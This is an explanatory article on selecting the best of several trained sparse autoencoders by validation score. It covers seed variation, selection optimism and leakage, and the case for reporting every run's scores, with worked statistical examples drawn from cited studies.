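# Choosing the best of several trained sparse autoencoders by validation score, and what the choice costs in reproducibility

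## How a sparse autoencoder is trained, scored and chosen

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one. When a language model processes text, each layer turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Individual numbers in the vector are hard to interpret because each one often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few items from a much larger set. Researchers hope that each item stands for one recognisable property of the text, such as a language, a topic or a threatening tone. AI safety researchers use SAEs to look for signs of harmful content and to study what a model has learned to reward or refuse.

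Training an SAE involves random choices and settings that nobody knows how to choose in advance. A research group therefore often trains several SAEs, scores each on held-out data, and reports results from the one that scores best. This method supports some claims better than others.

### From activations to a loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes one number for each of its units, the latents, and most of these numbers come out as zero. The decoder holds one direction per latent, multiplies each direction by that latent's number, and adds up the results to rebuild the original vector. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, write the standard version as follows, with x for the activation vector, h for the latents and x̂ for the reconstruction:

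$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D, \qquad L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss L is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the latents' values, which pushes latents towards zero. Training keeps every decoder direction at length one, because otherwise it could lower the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to compensate.

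Suppose a toy autoencoder takes two-number activations and has three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, with biases of −3, −3 and −0.5, and the decoder bias is zero. For x = (3, 4), the encoder computes 3 − 3 = 0 for latent 1, 4 − 3 = 1 for latent 2, and 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.5 = 4.5 for latent 3. The decoder returns 1 × (0, 1) + 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 4.6). The squared error is 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (1 + 4.5) = 0.55, so the loss is 1.00.

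Latent 3 alone, at a value of 5, would have rebuilt x exactly, but the penalty works against this by shrinking every positive value. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024) give this shrinkage as one reason to replace the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the toy SAE keeps only latent 3 and returns (2.7, 3.6). The loss is then just the reconstruction error, 0.25.

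A latent is a unit of the SAE, and a feature is the property of the input that someone interprets the latent as representing. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that people usually label a latent from the examples that activate it most strongly, so the label is based on those examples and not on the latent's direction.

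### What differs between runs

A run is one training of one configuration with one seed. The configuration covers everything the researcher sets apart from the seed:

- Architecture. Karvonen and colleagues compare seven, among them ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE learns nested sets of latents, each of which has to rebuild the input without the latents outside it.
- Width, the number of latents. The *SAEBench* SAEs have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000. Gao and colleagues went up to 16 million on GPT-4.
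- Sparsity, set through λ or k.
- Learning rate, the size of each training step. The largest rate at which training still converged fell with the square root of the width in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, so a good value for a small SAE can fail on a large one.
- Data, both its source and its amount. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, ran their model over the Pile, a public collection of web text, saved the activations of one layer, and trained on 5 to 50 million of them. Such a run took under an hour on one GPU. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their largest SAE.

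Researchers have to choose a level of sparsity, and this is difficult. Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural choice. They read this as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists, and added that confirming it would take many more experiments.

The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) explains that a neural network's seed determines where optimisation starts and may also set the order of the training examples. He counts it as a hyperparameter, but one for which nobody can explain in advance why one value should beat another. This is a good reason to keep the seed separate from the configuration, since another group can apply a better learning rate to new data but has no reason to expect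 the same seed to help there.

### Why the seed matters

The seed matters because the loss has many points where training can settle. One reason is that the encoder's output is multiplied by the decoder's weights, so the best setting of each half depends on the other. Another is that latents switch on and off, which divides the space of possible weights into regions with different active latents. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove that, within each region, an approximation of the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in either half when the other is fixed. It is not convex over both halves and all regions together.

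Their smallest example has two true features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE with two latents, of which at most one may be active at a time. The ideal SAE gives each feature its own latent and has zero loss. Suppose instead that latent 1 fires with value 1 for both features, its decoder direction is (½, ½), and latent 2 never fires. The SAE then reconstructs each feature as (½, ½), with a squared error of ½ per feature and a total loss of 1. The gradient is zero for both the encoder and the decoder, so training makes no further progress. Tang and colleagues prove that such points are common. One exists for every grouping of the true features that an encoder can produce and in which some latent covers two or more features.

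The proof assumes very sparse features and omits the bias terms, and it does not establish how often real training gets stuck. Some practical evidence suggests that it does. Gao and colleagues found that without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents could go dead, or stop firing altogether. With two countermeasures, 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead. Tang and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B and reached a lower final loss when they reset dead latents after 5,000 steps.

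A low loss does not show that an SAE has learned the true features. When an SAE has more latents than there are true features, many different weight settings reach zero error, and Tang and colleagues show a synthetic case in which the learned directions match none of the true ones. So two seeds can end at different losses, or at the same loss with different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that real SAEs that differ only in seed learn partly different features. Training-seed variation means differences of this kind between SAEs with the same configuration but different seeds.

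### The common scores

Reconstruction error is the mean squared distance between x and x̂. Researchers usually divide it by the error from always guessing the average activation. This ratio is the normalised error, and one minus the ratio is the explained variance. If the average activation in the toy case were zero, the ReLU version would have a normalised error of 0.45 / 25, or 1.8%, on that one vector. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing the error across widths, because reconstruction is easier for a wider SAE.

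L0 is the mean number of active latents per input. In the toy case, it was 2 with ReLU and 1 with TopK. Error and L0 have to be read together, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200 before comparing methods. A related score, loss recovered, measures how well the language model still predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. It is 1 if the replacement doesn't worsen prediction and 0 if it is no better than setting the activation to zero.

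Sparse probing tests the latents against concepts labelled by people, such as positive sentiment. The evaluator picks the few latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, trains a linear classifier on those latents alone, and reports its accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues focus on the strictest case, a single latent per concept.

In automated interpretation, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of it. The model then gets a new mix of activating and random passages and uses the description to predict which ones activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

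Which SAE is best can depend on the score used. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on an image model and checked them against labelled object classes. Their ReLU SAE had a lower normalised error than their Matryoshka SAE with TopK (0.166 against 0.207), but the Matryoshka SAE had a well-matched latent for 58% of the classes, compared with 26% for the ReLU SAE. The reliability of the scores is also disputed, for example in Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

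In automated interpretation, the same SAE's score also varies with the sample of passages used. This evaluation noise needs to be tracked separately from variation between training seeds. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) separates the two cleanly by training its SAEs with seeds 1 to 5 and using separate sampling seeds to fix every random draw in a measurement.

### Choosing one SAE out of N

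Best-of-N selection, done properly, goes like this:

1. Divide the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing among runs, and a test set that nobody touches until the choice is final.
2. Draw N configurations and train each of them once.
3. Score all N SAEs on the validation set with a measure fixed beforehand.
4. Keep the SAE with the best score.
5. Score that one SAE on the test set, once, and report the result.

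Step 5 is needed because the winner's validation score tends to be higher than its score on new data. Suppose that ten SAEs would all score 0.80 on unlimited data, and that sampling noise in the validation set shifts each score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the ten scores will then average about 0.815, even though no SAE is better than another. The difference between the winner's validation score and its expected score on new data is the optimism of the selection. It is smaller when all the SAEs are scored on the same validation examples and the noise is largely shared.

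A grid search tries every combination of a few listed values. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, crossed five learning rates with five sparsity coefficients, chose by reconstruction error on the validation set, and reported the test accuracy of the image classifier they built on the result. Choosing by reconstruction error tends to favour weaker sparsity penalties, which generally make reconstruction easier. For ImageNet they had no test split and evaluated on the development set alone. Beattie and colleagues crossed six learning rates with four coefficients, chose by probe performance on the training split of a labelled image collection, and reported results on its validation split. Because their SAEs had learned from other images, the training split served as a validation set and the validation split as a test set.

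A random search draws each setting from a range. *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015), an early study with a different type of autoencoder, used 100 runs per dataset, each with a randomly drawn learning rate, noise level, width and activation function.

A search over seeds alone holds the configuration fixed, so every difference between candidates is training-seed variation or evaluation noise. In one of the language-processing examples Bethard quotes, the researchers trained several models from random starting weights and kept the one that did best on the validation set. A grid with one run per cell doesn't separate the effect of the settings from chance variation between runs, and the winning cell may have scored best because of either. Giving every run the same starting weights and data order, as the experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) do, makes the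 comparison fairer but tests the settings from only that one start. Repeating each cell with several seeds addresses the problem directly but multiplies the number of training runs.

Validation and test data are not always kept separate. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which trains three seeds per configuration, chooses the penalty strength on validation data and reports most results on test data. But ImageNet's test labels are not public, so the paper uses the validation images again for scores that need labels. It argues that nothing leaked, because the choice used only reconstruction and a label-free measure of how coherent each latent is. That is mostly right, but the choice still depended on the images, and a penalty that happens to look coherent on those images may also score well on their labels.

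### Three claims that can rest on the winner

Once a group has its winner, it can use it to support quite different statements:

- This SAE performs well.
- This recipe produces SAEs that perform well.
- These are features the model uses.

A claim about one SAE needs the least evidence. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), for instance, trained SAEs on several language models as a basis for detecting unsafe content. For one model, GPT-oss, it trained several SAEs at different sparsity weights because its detection methods work best at different weights. A clean test set is enough to support a claim that a detector built on one particular SAE catches unsafe text. As long as other people can get the chosen SAE's weights, it doesn't matter how many runs were discarded or whether a second training run would give the same latents.

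A claim about a recipe covers SAEs that nobody has trained yet, so a selected SAE's score on an untouched test set is not enough to support it. Suppose ten seeds of one configuration have true scores that average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and validation picks out the best one without error. Its true score will be about 0.83, and the test set will confirm this, but a reader who follows the recipe once should still expect 0.80. "Train ten and keep the best" is also a legitimate recipe, but then the reader needs to know that N was ten and has to train ten SAEs to follow it. When Gao and colleagues say that TopK gives a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than ReLU, they are recommending a recipe, and the natural evidence for such a claim is the spread of scores over repeated runs.

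A claim about features is a claim about the language model, and the SAE is only a tool for studying it. *SAFER* (2025) describes a typical procedure on a reward model, a network that scores answers for use in training. The researchers took the SAE latents whose activation differed most between preferred and rejected answers and asked GPT-4o to rate each one's relevance to safety. They labelled the latents with the top rating of 5 as safety-related features. A high validation score for the SAE would add little support to that label. Karvonen and colleagues note that an SAE of unlimited width could in theory reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per input and explain nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a minimum test. If the usual scores show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, trained SAEs should clearly outscore ones whose components stay frozen at random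 values.

Interventions come closer to showing that the model uses the latents. One test in *SAEBench* moves latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. If the edit works, the edited latents affect the model's output. An SAE trained from another seed might still divide the same information among different latents, with different labels, and pass the same test.

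## The case for keeping the best run

Choosing a winner on validation data is a routine step in SAE research that a paper may describe in only a line. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), which looks for spatial reasoning inside language models, uses SAEs with a sparsity coefficient of 0.001, chosen from four values in a validation sweep. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) searched over learning rates and widths as well, aiming to get as close as possible to 90% explained variance with the smallest L0. It then combines several SAEs into an ensemble, as an alternative to keeping a single winner.

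People use SAEs one at a time, which is the practical argument for keeping the best run. In the two-feature example from Tang and colleagues, one seed might reach zero loss while another gets stuck with both features on a single latent. Nobody who had the first SAE would study the second, and the average of their scores would match neither.

The SAE with the best validation score may have won partly by luck. Its average score on an untouched test set is still an unbiased estimate of its score on similar data, because the test examples did not influence its training or selection.

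### Bethard's safe and risky uses of seeds

Bethard makes the general case in *We need to talk about random seeds*, an opinion piece about language-processing research. He argues that if the seed is a hyperparameter, researchers should tune it like any other, by trying several at random and keeping the one that does best on validation data. He cites a 2020 study by Dodge and colleagues, who tuned seeds this way and got simple models to beat the published scores of more complex ones on several standard language tasks.

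Bethard read 85 articles published from 2015 to 2021 in the ACL Anthology, a large collection of language-processing papers, and sorted them by their main use of seeds.

| Use of seeds | Bethard's verdict | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trying several seeds and keeping the best model | Safe | 12 |
| Combining models from several seeds in an ensemble | Safe | 13 |
| Measuring how much results vary with the seed | Safe | 12 |
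| Fixing one seed for all experiments | Risky | 24 |
| Comparing architectures by their scores over seeds | Risky | 24 |

The counts are rough because his search found only articles that contained both "random seed" and "neural network", and he sorted them alone. He thinks the true share of single-seed papers is higher, because many such papers never mention a seed.

He gives two reasons why fixing one seed is risky. Researchers often fix the seed so that others can replicate their results, but the same seed can still give different results, especially on GPUs. An untuned seed will also tend to understate what the architecture can do. If a group can run only one seed, he accepts that, but thinks it should acknowledge that it may be underestimating performance. The first reason also applies to best-of-N selection, because others may be unable to recreate the best run from its seed alone, so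 the group needs to publish the weights.

The other risky use is to train two architectures with many seeds each and compare the two sets of scores. Some researchers had recommended this as fairer than comparing single scores. Bethard's objection depends on the purpose of the comparison:

- If the purpose is to find out which architecture can produce the best model, most seeds yield models that are not the best, and their scores are beside the point. He would tune the seed for each architecture and then resample the test set many times to see how certain the difference between the two winners is.
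- If the purpose is to compare the architectures in general, varying only the seed covers a small and biased part of what each can produce. He would draw all the hyperparameters at random, with the seed as one of them.

The second objection is much weaker when a paper recommends exact settings. A reader who copies those settings changes little except the seed, so that reader needs to know the spread over seeds. In objecting to untuned seeds, Bethard also assumes that the goal is to get the best model an architecture can produce. If the goal is instead to predict the result of one new training run, the score from an arbitrary seed is a noisy estimate, and tuning the seed biases that estimate.

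His case for selection is most convincing when the validation score measures how well the model does its intended task, such as accuracy on a language task. SAE validation scores don't always do this. Reconstruction error, for instance, is only a proxy for whether the latents are meaningful.

### Eighteen settings and a separate test set

In one study, the validation score matches the SAEs' purpose well. Onysk and Huys (2026), in *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition*, trained SAEs to predict depression scores from what people wrote. The 706 participants answered open questions about their symptoms and then filled in the PHQ-9, a standard nine-item depression questionnaire. The researchers ran the written answers through a language model, averaged its activations into one vector per participant, and trained SAEs on those vectors. The loss combined the usual reconstruction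 and sparsity terms with terms for the error in predicting the nine item scores and their total, which makes this a supervised variant of the SAE.

Onysk and Huys used 70% of the participants for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, or roughly 494, 106 and 106 people. For each layer of the language model, they searched a grid of:

- two learning rates (0.001 and 0.0001)
- three sparsity weights (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2)
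- three widths (one, two and four times the length of the activation vector).

That makes 18 settings per layer. They picked the best setting by its validation loss and by the correlation between predicted and true scores on the validation participants. On the test participants, predictions from the best layer correlated with the true scores at about 0.6 or higher, with some variation between items.

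An unbiased score can still be imprecise. With 106 people, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.6 runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. To keep the score unbiased, the researchers also have to avoid using the test participants for any choice, including the choice of layer. They explain in the Methods section how they chose the settings within each layer, but not which participants they used to choose the best layer. If they compared the layers on the test participants, the best layer's score is somewhat too high.

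In a second study in the same paper, 553 participants listened to fictional diaries and wrote continuations. Onysk and Huys scored each continuation with the SAEs they had already trained, and the score for low mood predicted the change in the writer's mood. They averaged the scores over layers instead of using the best layer, so a lucky choice of layer could not have inflated this result.

### The best seed as an example that something is possible

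Zhang and colleagues had a different reason to keep the best seed. Their theorems concern what an SAE could represent with the right weights. They define a concept as a set of data points and ask whether some group of latents is active together on exactly those points.

In a ReLU SAE, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. One latent can therefore separate a cluster at the edge of the data from the rest, but not a cluster with others all around it. Several latents together can isolate a surrounded cluster if no outside points lie in or right up against its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the cluster.

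Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on two-dimensional clusters of points, with ten seeds per configuration, and showed the seed with the highest F1. F1 combines the share of selected points that belong to the concept with the share of the concept's points that the latents select. For a surrounded cluster, the best ReLU SAE at one sparsity level had an F1 of 0.405 with a single latent and 0.887 with seven. They say they report the best seed because their theory is constructive, meaning that the proofs build suitable weights.

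This is a sound reason, because one good example is enough to show that suitable weights exist, even if the other nine seeds did worse. Choosing the seed by F1 and also reporting F1 does bias the reported score slightly upward. The part of that bias due to sampling should be small, since each cluster had 10,000 points.

The argument does not show how often training finds such weights, and Zhang and colleagues state that their theorems leave this open. In an appendix, they give the mean and standard deviation over all ten seeds. The overall trends were the same as for the best seeds, but the seed could substantially affect how well an SAE learned a concept, even when they used only one latent. When they analyzed how the learned concepts overlap and nest, they pooled the SAEs from every seed to capture their diversity.

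### Can a choice made without labels leak into a labelled score?

Sometimes a group has no labelled test set to hold out. *Beyond the Hard Budget* tests whether an extra sparsity penalty makes TopK SAEs on image models easier to interpret. It tries two penalties, one that pushes down the latents the TopK rule leaves out and one that concentrates the activation on fewer latents. The researchers chose each penalty's strength separately for every combination of three image models, two datasets and three values of k, making 36 choices in all.

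The researchers chose the penalty strength with the highest mean monosemanticity on the validation images, as long as reconstruction was no worse than without the penalty. The monosemanticity of a latent is the average similarity between the images that activate it, with more weight on strong activations. Measuring it requires no labels, unlike class purity, which is the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class. Because the labels of ImageNet's test images are not public, the researchers measured purity on the same validation images they had used to choose the strength. They argue that this cannot bias the purity scores, because the choice was made without labels.

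But a leak doesn't require labels. It requires only that the two scores tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same images. Suppose each candidate SAE has a selection score S and a reported score R, both measured on one set of images, and each score differs from its true value by some random error. Picking the highest S tends to pick a candidate whose error in S is positive. If the errors are normally distributed and independent between candidates, the average error in R for the winner is

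$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error in } R] = \rho \, \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S} \, \mathbb{E}[\text{error in } S]$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors and σ is the standard deviation of each. With ten equally good candidates, this comes to 1.54 × ρ × σ_R. If their true purity is 0.25, σ_R is 0.01 and ρ is 0.6, the winner's reported purity will average about 0.259. No label played any part in the choice, and the score is still too high. It would be unbiased only if ρ were zero.

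ρ is likely to be positive here because an image model tends to represent images of the same class similarly. If the validation set happens to contain an unusually uniform group of images for some latent, that latent's monosemanticity and purity will both rise.

The published results also suggest that the two scores follow the same property. *Beyond the Hard Budget* has 18 ImageNet comparisons between a penalised SAE and its baseline. Across them, the gain in mean monosemanticity and the gain in purity have a correlation of about 0.91, or about 0.71 without the two comparisons that had the largest purity gains. The published monosemanticity scores come from the test images and the purity scores from the validation images, so the correlation mostly reflects real differences between the SAEs and is not a measurement of ρ. But it does make it unlikely that the errors are unrelated when both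 scores come from the same images.

The paper's argument fails in principle, but the leak is probably small. The validation set had 50,000 images, and the purity score averages over thousands of latents. The largest published standard deviation of this score across the three seeds is 0.0039, and much of that is probably variation between training runs. Even if σ_R were that large, ρ were 1 and the search had compared ten equally good strengths, the leak would be only about 0.006.

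The first penalty raised purity by 0.014 to 0.140, which is too much for such a leak to explain. The second penalty's effect is less clear, because on SigLIP2, one of the three image models, it raised purity by at most 0.002, and a leak could account for all of that. Averaging over many configurations wouldn't remove this bias, because the leak pushes every score in the same direction.

It is also somewhat reassuring that in the researchers' own sweeps on the other dataset, Open Images, monosemanticity improved over a broad range of penalty strengths, so the gain did not depend on finding one lucky value. A simple remedy would be to choose the penalty strength on half of the validation images and compute purity on the other half, which would require no new training.

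### Claims the winner can support

Testing the selected SAE on data not used for training or selection supports the claim that this particular SAE performs well. The test data need to resemble the data people will use it on. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, give an example of what can happen when they don't. They trained SAEs on embeddings of medical texts, the vectors that a search system uses to match questions with documents. All the training data came from one dataset, CURE, and they tested the SAEs on separate CURE questions and on five other datasets.

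With embeddings from Google's Gemini model, a version with 256 active latents scored 59.85 on CURE, which rates how well the system ranks documents on a scale from 0 to 100. A version with 3,072 active latents, which is hardly sparse, scored 62.07. On a dataset of medical questions from an online forum, the sparser version did better, scoring 47.86 against 38.67. A group that used CURE to choose between them would have an accurate score for CURE but would pick the worse model for the forum questions.

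A claim about a training recipe needs a different kind of selection. Bouchacourt and Brison chose their settings by the mean validation score over several seeds, and took the smallest width where the confidence intervals overlapped. They then reported the mean test score over three seeds with a 95% interval. One lucky seed has less influence on such a choice, and the mean is close to what a reader should expect from one new run. Some luck can remain if the same runs are used both to choose the settings and to report the score. Some intervals are also wide with only three seeds, such as one SAE's score of 20.64 ± 8.57 on a biology dataset.

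Choosing the best run helps least with claims about features. Onysk and Huys used their chosen SAEs to alter the language model's activations, and for most questionnaire items they could shift its answers towards milder or more severe symptoms. But they don't mention repeating the training with other seeds, so it is unclear whether a second SAE would yield the same directions. A high test score can't settle that. Comparing runs from several seeds could, but a group that keeps only its best run discards the SAEs needed for the comparison.

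## The case for reporting every run

Only some of the causes of a winning validation score carry over to new data or a new training run. Researchers who want every run reported point out that readers can't separate those causes when a paper gives only the best score. A simple model of the scores shows how much each cause contributes.

### What a winning score is made of

Suppose a group trains N SAEs, each with a randomly drawn configuration and a new seed. Write the validation score of run i as

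$$V_i = \mu + a_i + s_i + e_i$$

Here μ is the mean score over all the runs the group might have trained. The configuration effect a is how far that configuration's average over seeds lies from μ. The seed effect s is what this particular seed adds or takes away. The evaluation noise e is the difference between the SAE's score on this validation set and its score on unlimited data. Assume that the three effects are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations σ_a, σ_s and σ_e. The winner's score then averages

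$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{win}}] = \mu + c(N)\,\sigma, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where c(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.85 for three runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

Each effect contributes to the winner's lead in proportion to its variance. For the configuration effect,

$$\mathbb{E}[a_{\text{win}}] = c(N)\,\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma}$$

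and the same formula holds for s and e. The reason is that the selection uses only the total score. If a run scores d above the mean, the best estimate of its configuration effect is d × σ_a²/σ², and winning tells us nothing further about how d divides up. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same split for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the best rewrite. They identify it with the breeder's equation from genetics, by which offspring inherit only the heritable share of their selected parents' advantage.

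Suppose ten runs have a mean score of 0.850, with standard deviations of 0.010 from configuration, 0.010 from seed and 0.020 from evaluation noise. The total standard deviation is √0.0006, or about 0.0245, so the best run's expected lead over the mean is 1.54 × 0.0245 = 0.038. One sixth of that lead comes from the configuration, one sixth from the seed and two thirds from evaluation noise. On a fresh test set, the evaluation noise is new, so its share of the lead disappears. If someone else trains the winning configuration with a new seed, the seed's share disappears too.

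| Runs (N) | Winner on validation | Winner on a fresh test set | Same recipe, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 3 | 0.871 | 0.857 | 0.853 |
| 5 | 0.878 | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.888 | 0.863 | 0.856 |
| 20 | 0.896 | 0.865 | 0.858 |

With ten runs, the winner scores 0.888 on validation data but 0.863 on a clean test set, and the difference is the optimism in the validation score. A rerun of its recipe with a new seed scores 0.856, because it loses the winner's lucky seed. This second gap remains even with a perfect test set, and better validation data widens it because selection then finds lucky seeds more reliably. With no evaluation noise, the winner would score 0.872 on both validation and test data, and a rerun would score 0.861.

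The noise in this model must differ between runs. If the validation examples happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together and the same SAE wins. An error shared by every run makes the winner's score less certain, but it does not affect the choice and is zero on average. If three quarters of the noise variance in the example were shared, the optimism would fall from 0.025 to 0.009, and the chosen SAE would be better, scoring 0.868 on test data. This is a good reason to score all candidates on the same examples. In Hu and Tang's experiments, roughly half of the noise variance in the candidates' measured gains was shared.

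The normal distribution is the weakest assumption. A search usually includes some runs that fail badly, for example because the learning rate was too high, and these inflate the standard deviation without making the winner any better. Hu and Tang found that the normal model overstated how much of a winner's lead was real because some of their rewrites were catastrophic. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of algorithms that learn control policies, found that hyperparameters caused more variation than seeds over the whole search, but that the best configurations scored much closer together. Seed and evaluation noise may therefore matter more among the few runs that could plausibly win than the full spread suggests.

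### How large the effect is in practice

The formula for the winner's lead fits at least one large set of runs well. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with 10,000 different seeds. The mean accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. For 10,000 runs c(N) is about 3.85, so the formula gives about 90.9% for the best seed, and Picard observed 90.83%. He also fine-tuned a pretrained network on ImageNet with 50 seeds, with a mean of 75.48% and a standard deviation of 0.10 points. The formula gives 75.7% for the best of 50, and he observed 75.69%. These results support the formula, but they don't separate the seed's real effect from evaluation noise, because he scored each network on one set of images.

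Hu and Tang measured how much the selection score overstates accuracy. Their system wrote four new versions of an instruction at a time, scored them on a small set of questions, and kept the best if it beat the current version. In a preregistered study with 16 selection questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on 600 held-out questions. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Much of the gap with 16 questions built up because the system reused the same questions every round. In the first round, before any reuse, the average overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 questions and 3.2 with 64. Their model predicted overstatements of 9.0 and 3.8. These predictions were close only on average. In one setting, the model predicted 5.9 points and the actual overstatement was 1.9.

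Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, provide the best evidence that optimism is often modest. They trained 36,000 models on image and language tasks. In each search they drew 30 configurations, picked one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, and compared the two on the test set. If the validation and test sets are the same size, the average gap in test accuracy equals the optimism, because choosing and scoring on the test set inflates the score as much, on average, as choosing and scoring on the validation set.

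The gap was statistically significant on every benchmark, but for 20 of the 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark in the main results, it was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated searches. On CIFAR-10, the gap was exactly zero in 48% of searches, nearly always because both methods picked the same configuration. On MRPC, a much smaller language dataset, the gap was zero in only 13% of searches. Tuning all the architectures on the test set barely changed their rankings.

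This result should reassure people comparing methods that all had the same treatment, but it is less reassuring about a single reported score. Optimistic bias always raises the score, whereas noise can also lower it, so a bias smaller than the noise still accumulates over many papers. The bias also looks smaller beside this noise because the researchers drew new training and test data for every search. Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, found that redrawing the data changes scores more than changing the training seed does. For a small neural network predicting Californian house prices, test error varied over a range of 0.062 across 50 random splits of the data and 0.019 across 50 training seeds. They recommend using the same splits for every method in a comparison.

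### Ten tries against one

Selection does more damage when a paper compares a new method with a baseline. Suppose the new method is no better than the baseline, and scores for both follow the distribution in the worked example. The researchers train ten SAEs with the new method and keep the best, but run the baseline once. On untouched test data, the new method will average 0.863 and the baseline 0.850. Both scores are unbiased, but the difference of 0.013 comes entirely from training ten SAEs with the new method and only one with the baseline.

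*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) explains what can be concluded when one method gets more tries than another. If the method with fewer tries wins, giving it more would not change the result. If the method with more tries wins, the difference could come from the method, the extra tries or both. Papers that propose something new usually fall into this second case.

The better method can also depend on the size of the search. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random configurations each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network for rating the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten tries, but the neural network overtook it with more. When they compared ways of representing words, simple word vectors were best for searches of under two hours, fixed contextual vectors for searches of about six hours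 to a day, and fine-tuned contextual vectors for a search of ten days.

Giving each method the same number of tries helps, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. One method may have more settings to tune, need more compute per run, or have a search range that researchers have already narrowed over years of use. Someone comparing a new SAE architecture with an ordinary ReLU SAE faces all three problems. Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule makes such comparisons fair and ask for full reporting instead.

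### Reporting the distribution

The oldest remedy is to publish the scores of all runs, or at least describe their distribution. In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* (2017), Reimers and Gurevych trained 50,000 networks on five word-labelling tasks, such as finding the names of people and places in text. Changing only the seed moved the F1 scores of two then-recent systems by about one percentage point, enough to make the same system look either state of the art or mediocre. A companion paper, *Optimal Hyperparameters for Deep LSTM-Networks for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2017), reports a difference of up to 8.23 points between two seeds of the same network with the same settings. Picard recommends reporting the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum across seeds.

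The mean and standard deviation are more useful than the maximum because a reader can estimate the maximum from them. With a mean of 0.850 and a standard deviation of 0.0245, the best of ten runs should score about 0.888. A reader can't recover the mean and standard deviation from the maximum, because a best score of 0.888 out of ten runs also fits a mean of 0.880 and a standard deviation of 0.005. Anyone who plans to train only one SAE would much prefer the second recipe.

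When a paper compares architectures, Bethard's advice to vary all the hyperparameters and not just the seed still applies. Saying which runs shared a configuration also helps, because otherwise readers can't tell configuration effects from seed effects or predict what a rerun will score.

### The expected best score

A list of scores answers a further question that matters to anyone with a different budget: how good would the best of n runs have been? Dodge and colleagues showed in 2019 how to estimate this from runs the researchers have already done. Sort the B validation scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_B. The estimate is

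$$\hat{V}_n = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i \left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

The term in brackets is the probability that v_i is the highest of n scores drawn at random from the list with replacement. Suppose five SAEs score 0.83, 0.84, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.87. For n = 1, the weights are equal and the estimate is the mean, 0.850. For n = 2, the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the estimate is 0.858. Plotting the estimate for every n up to B shows what score a small budget would achieve and how much the extra runs raise it.

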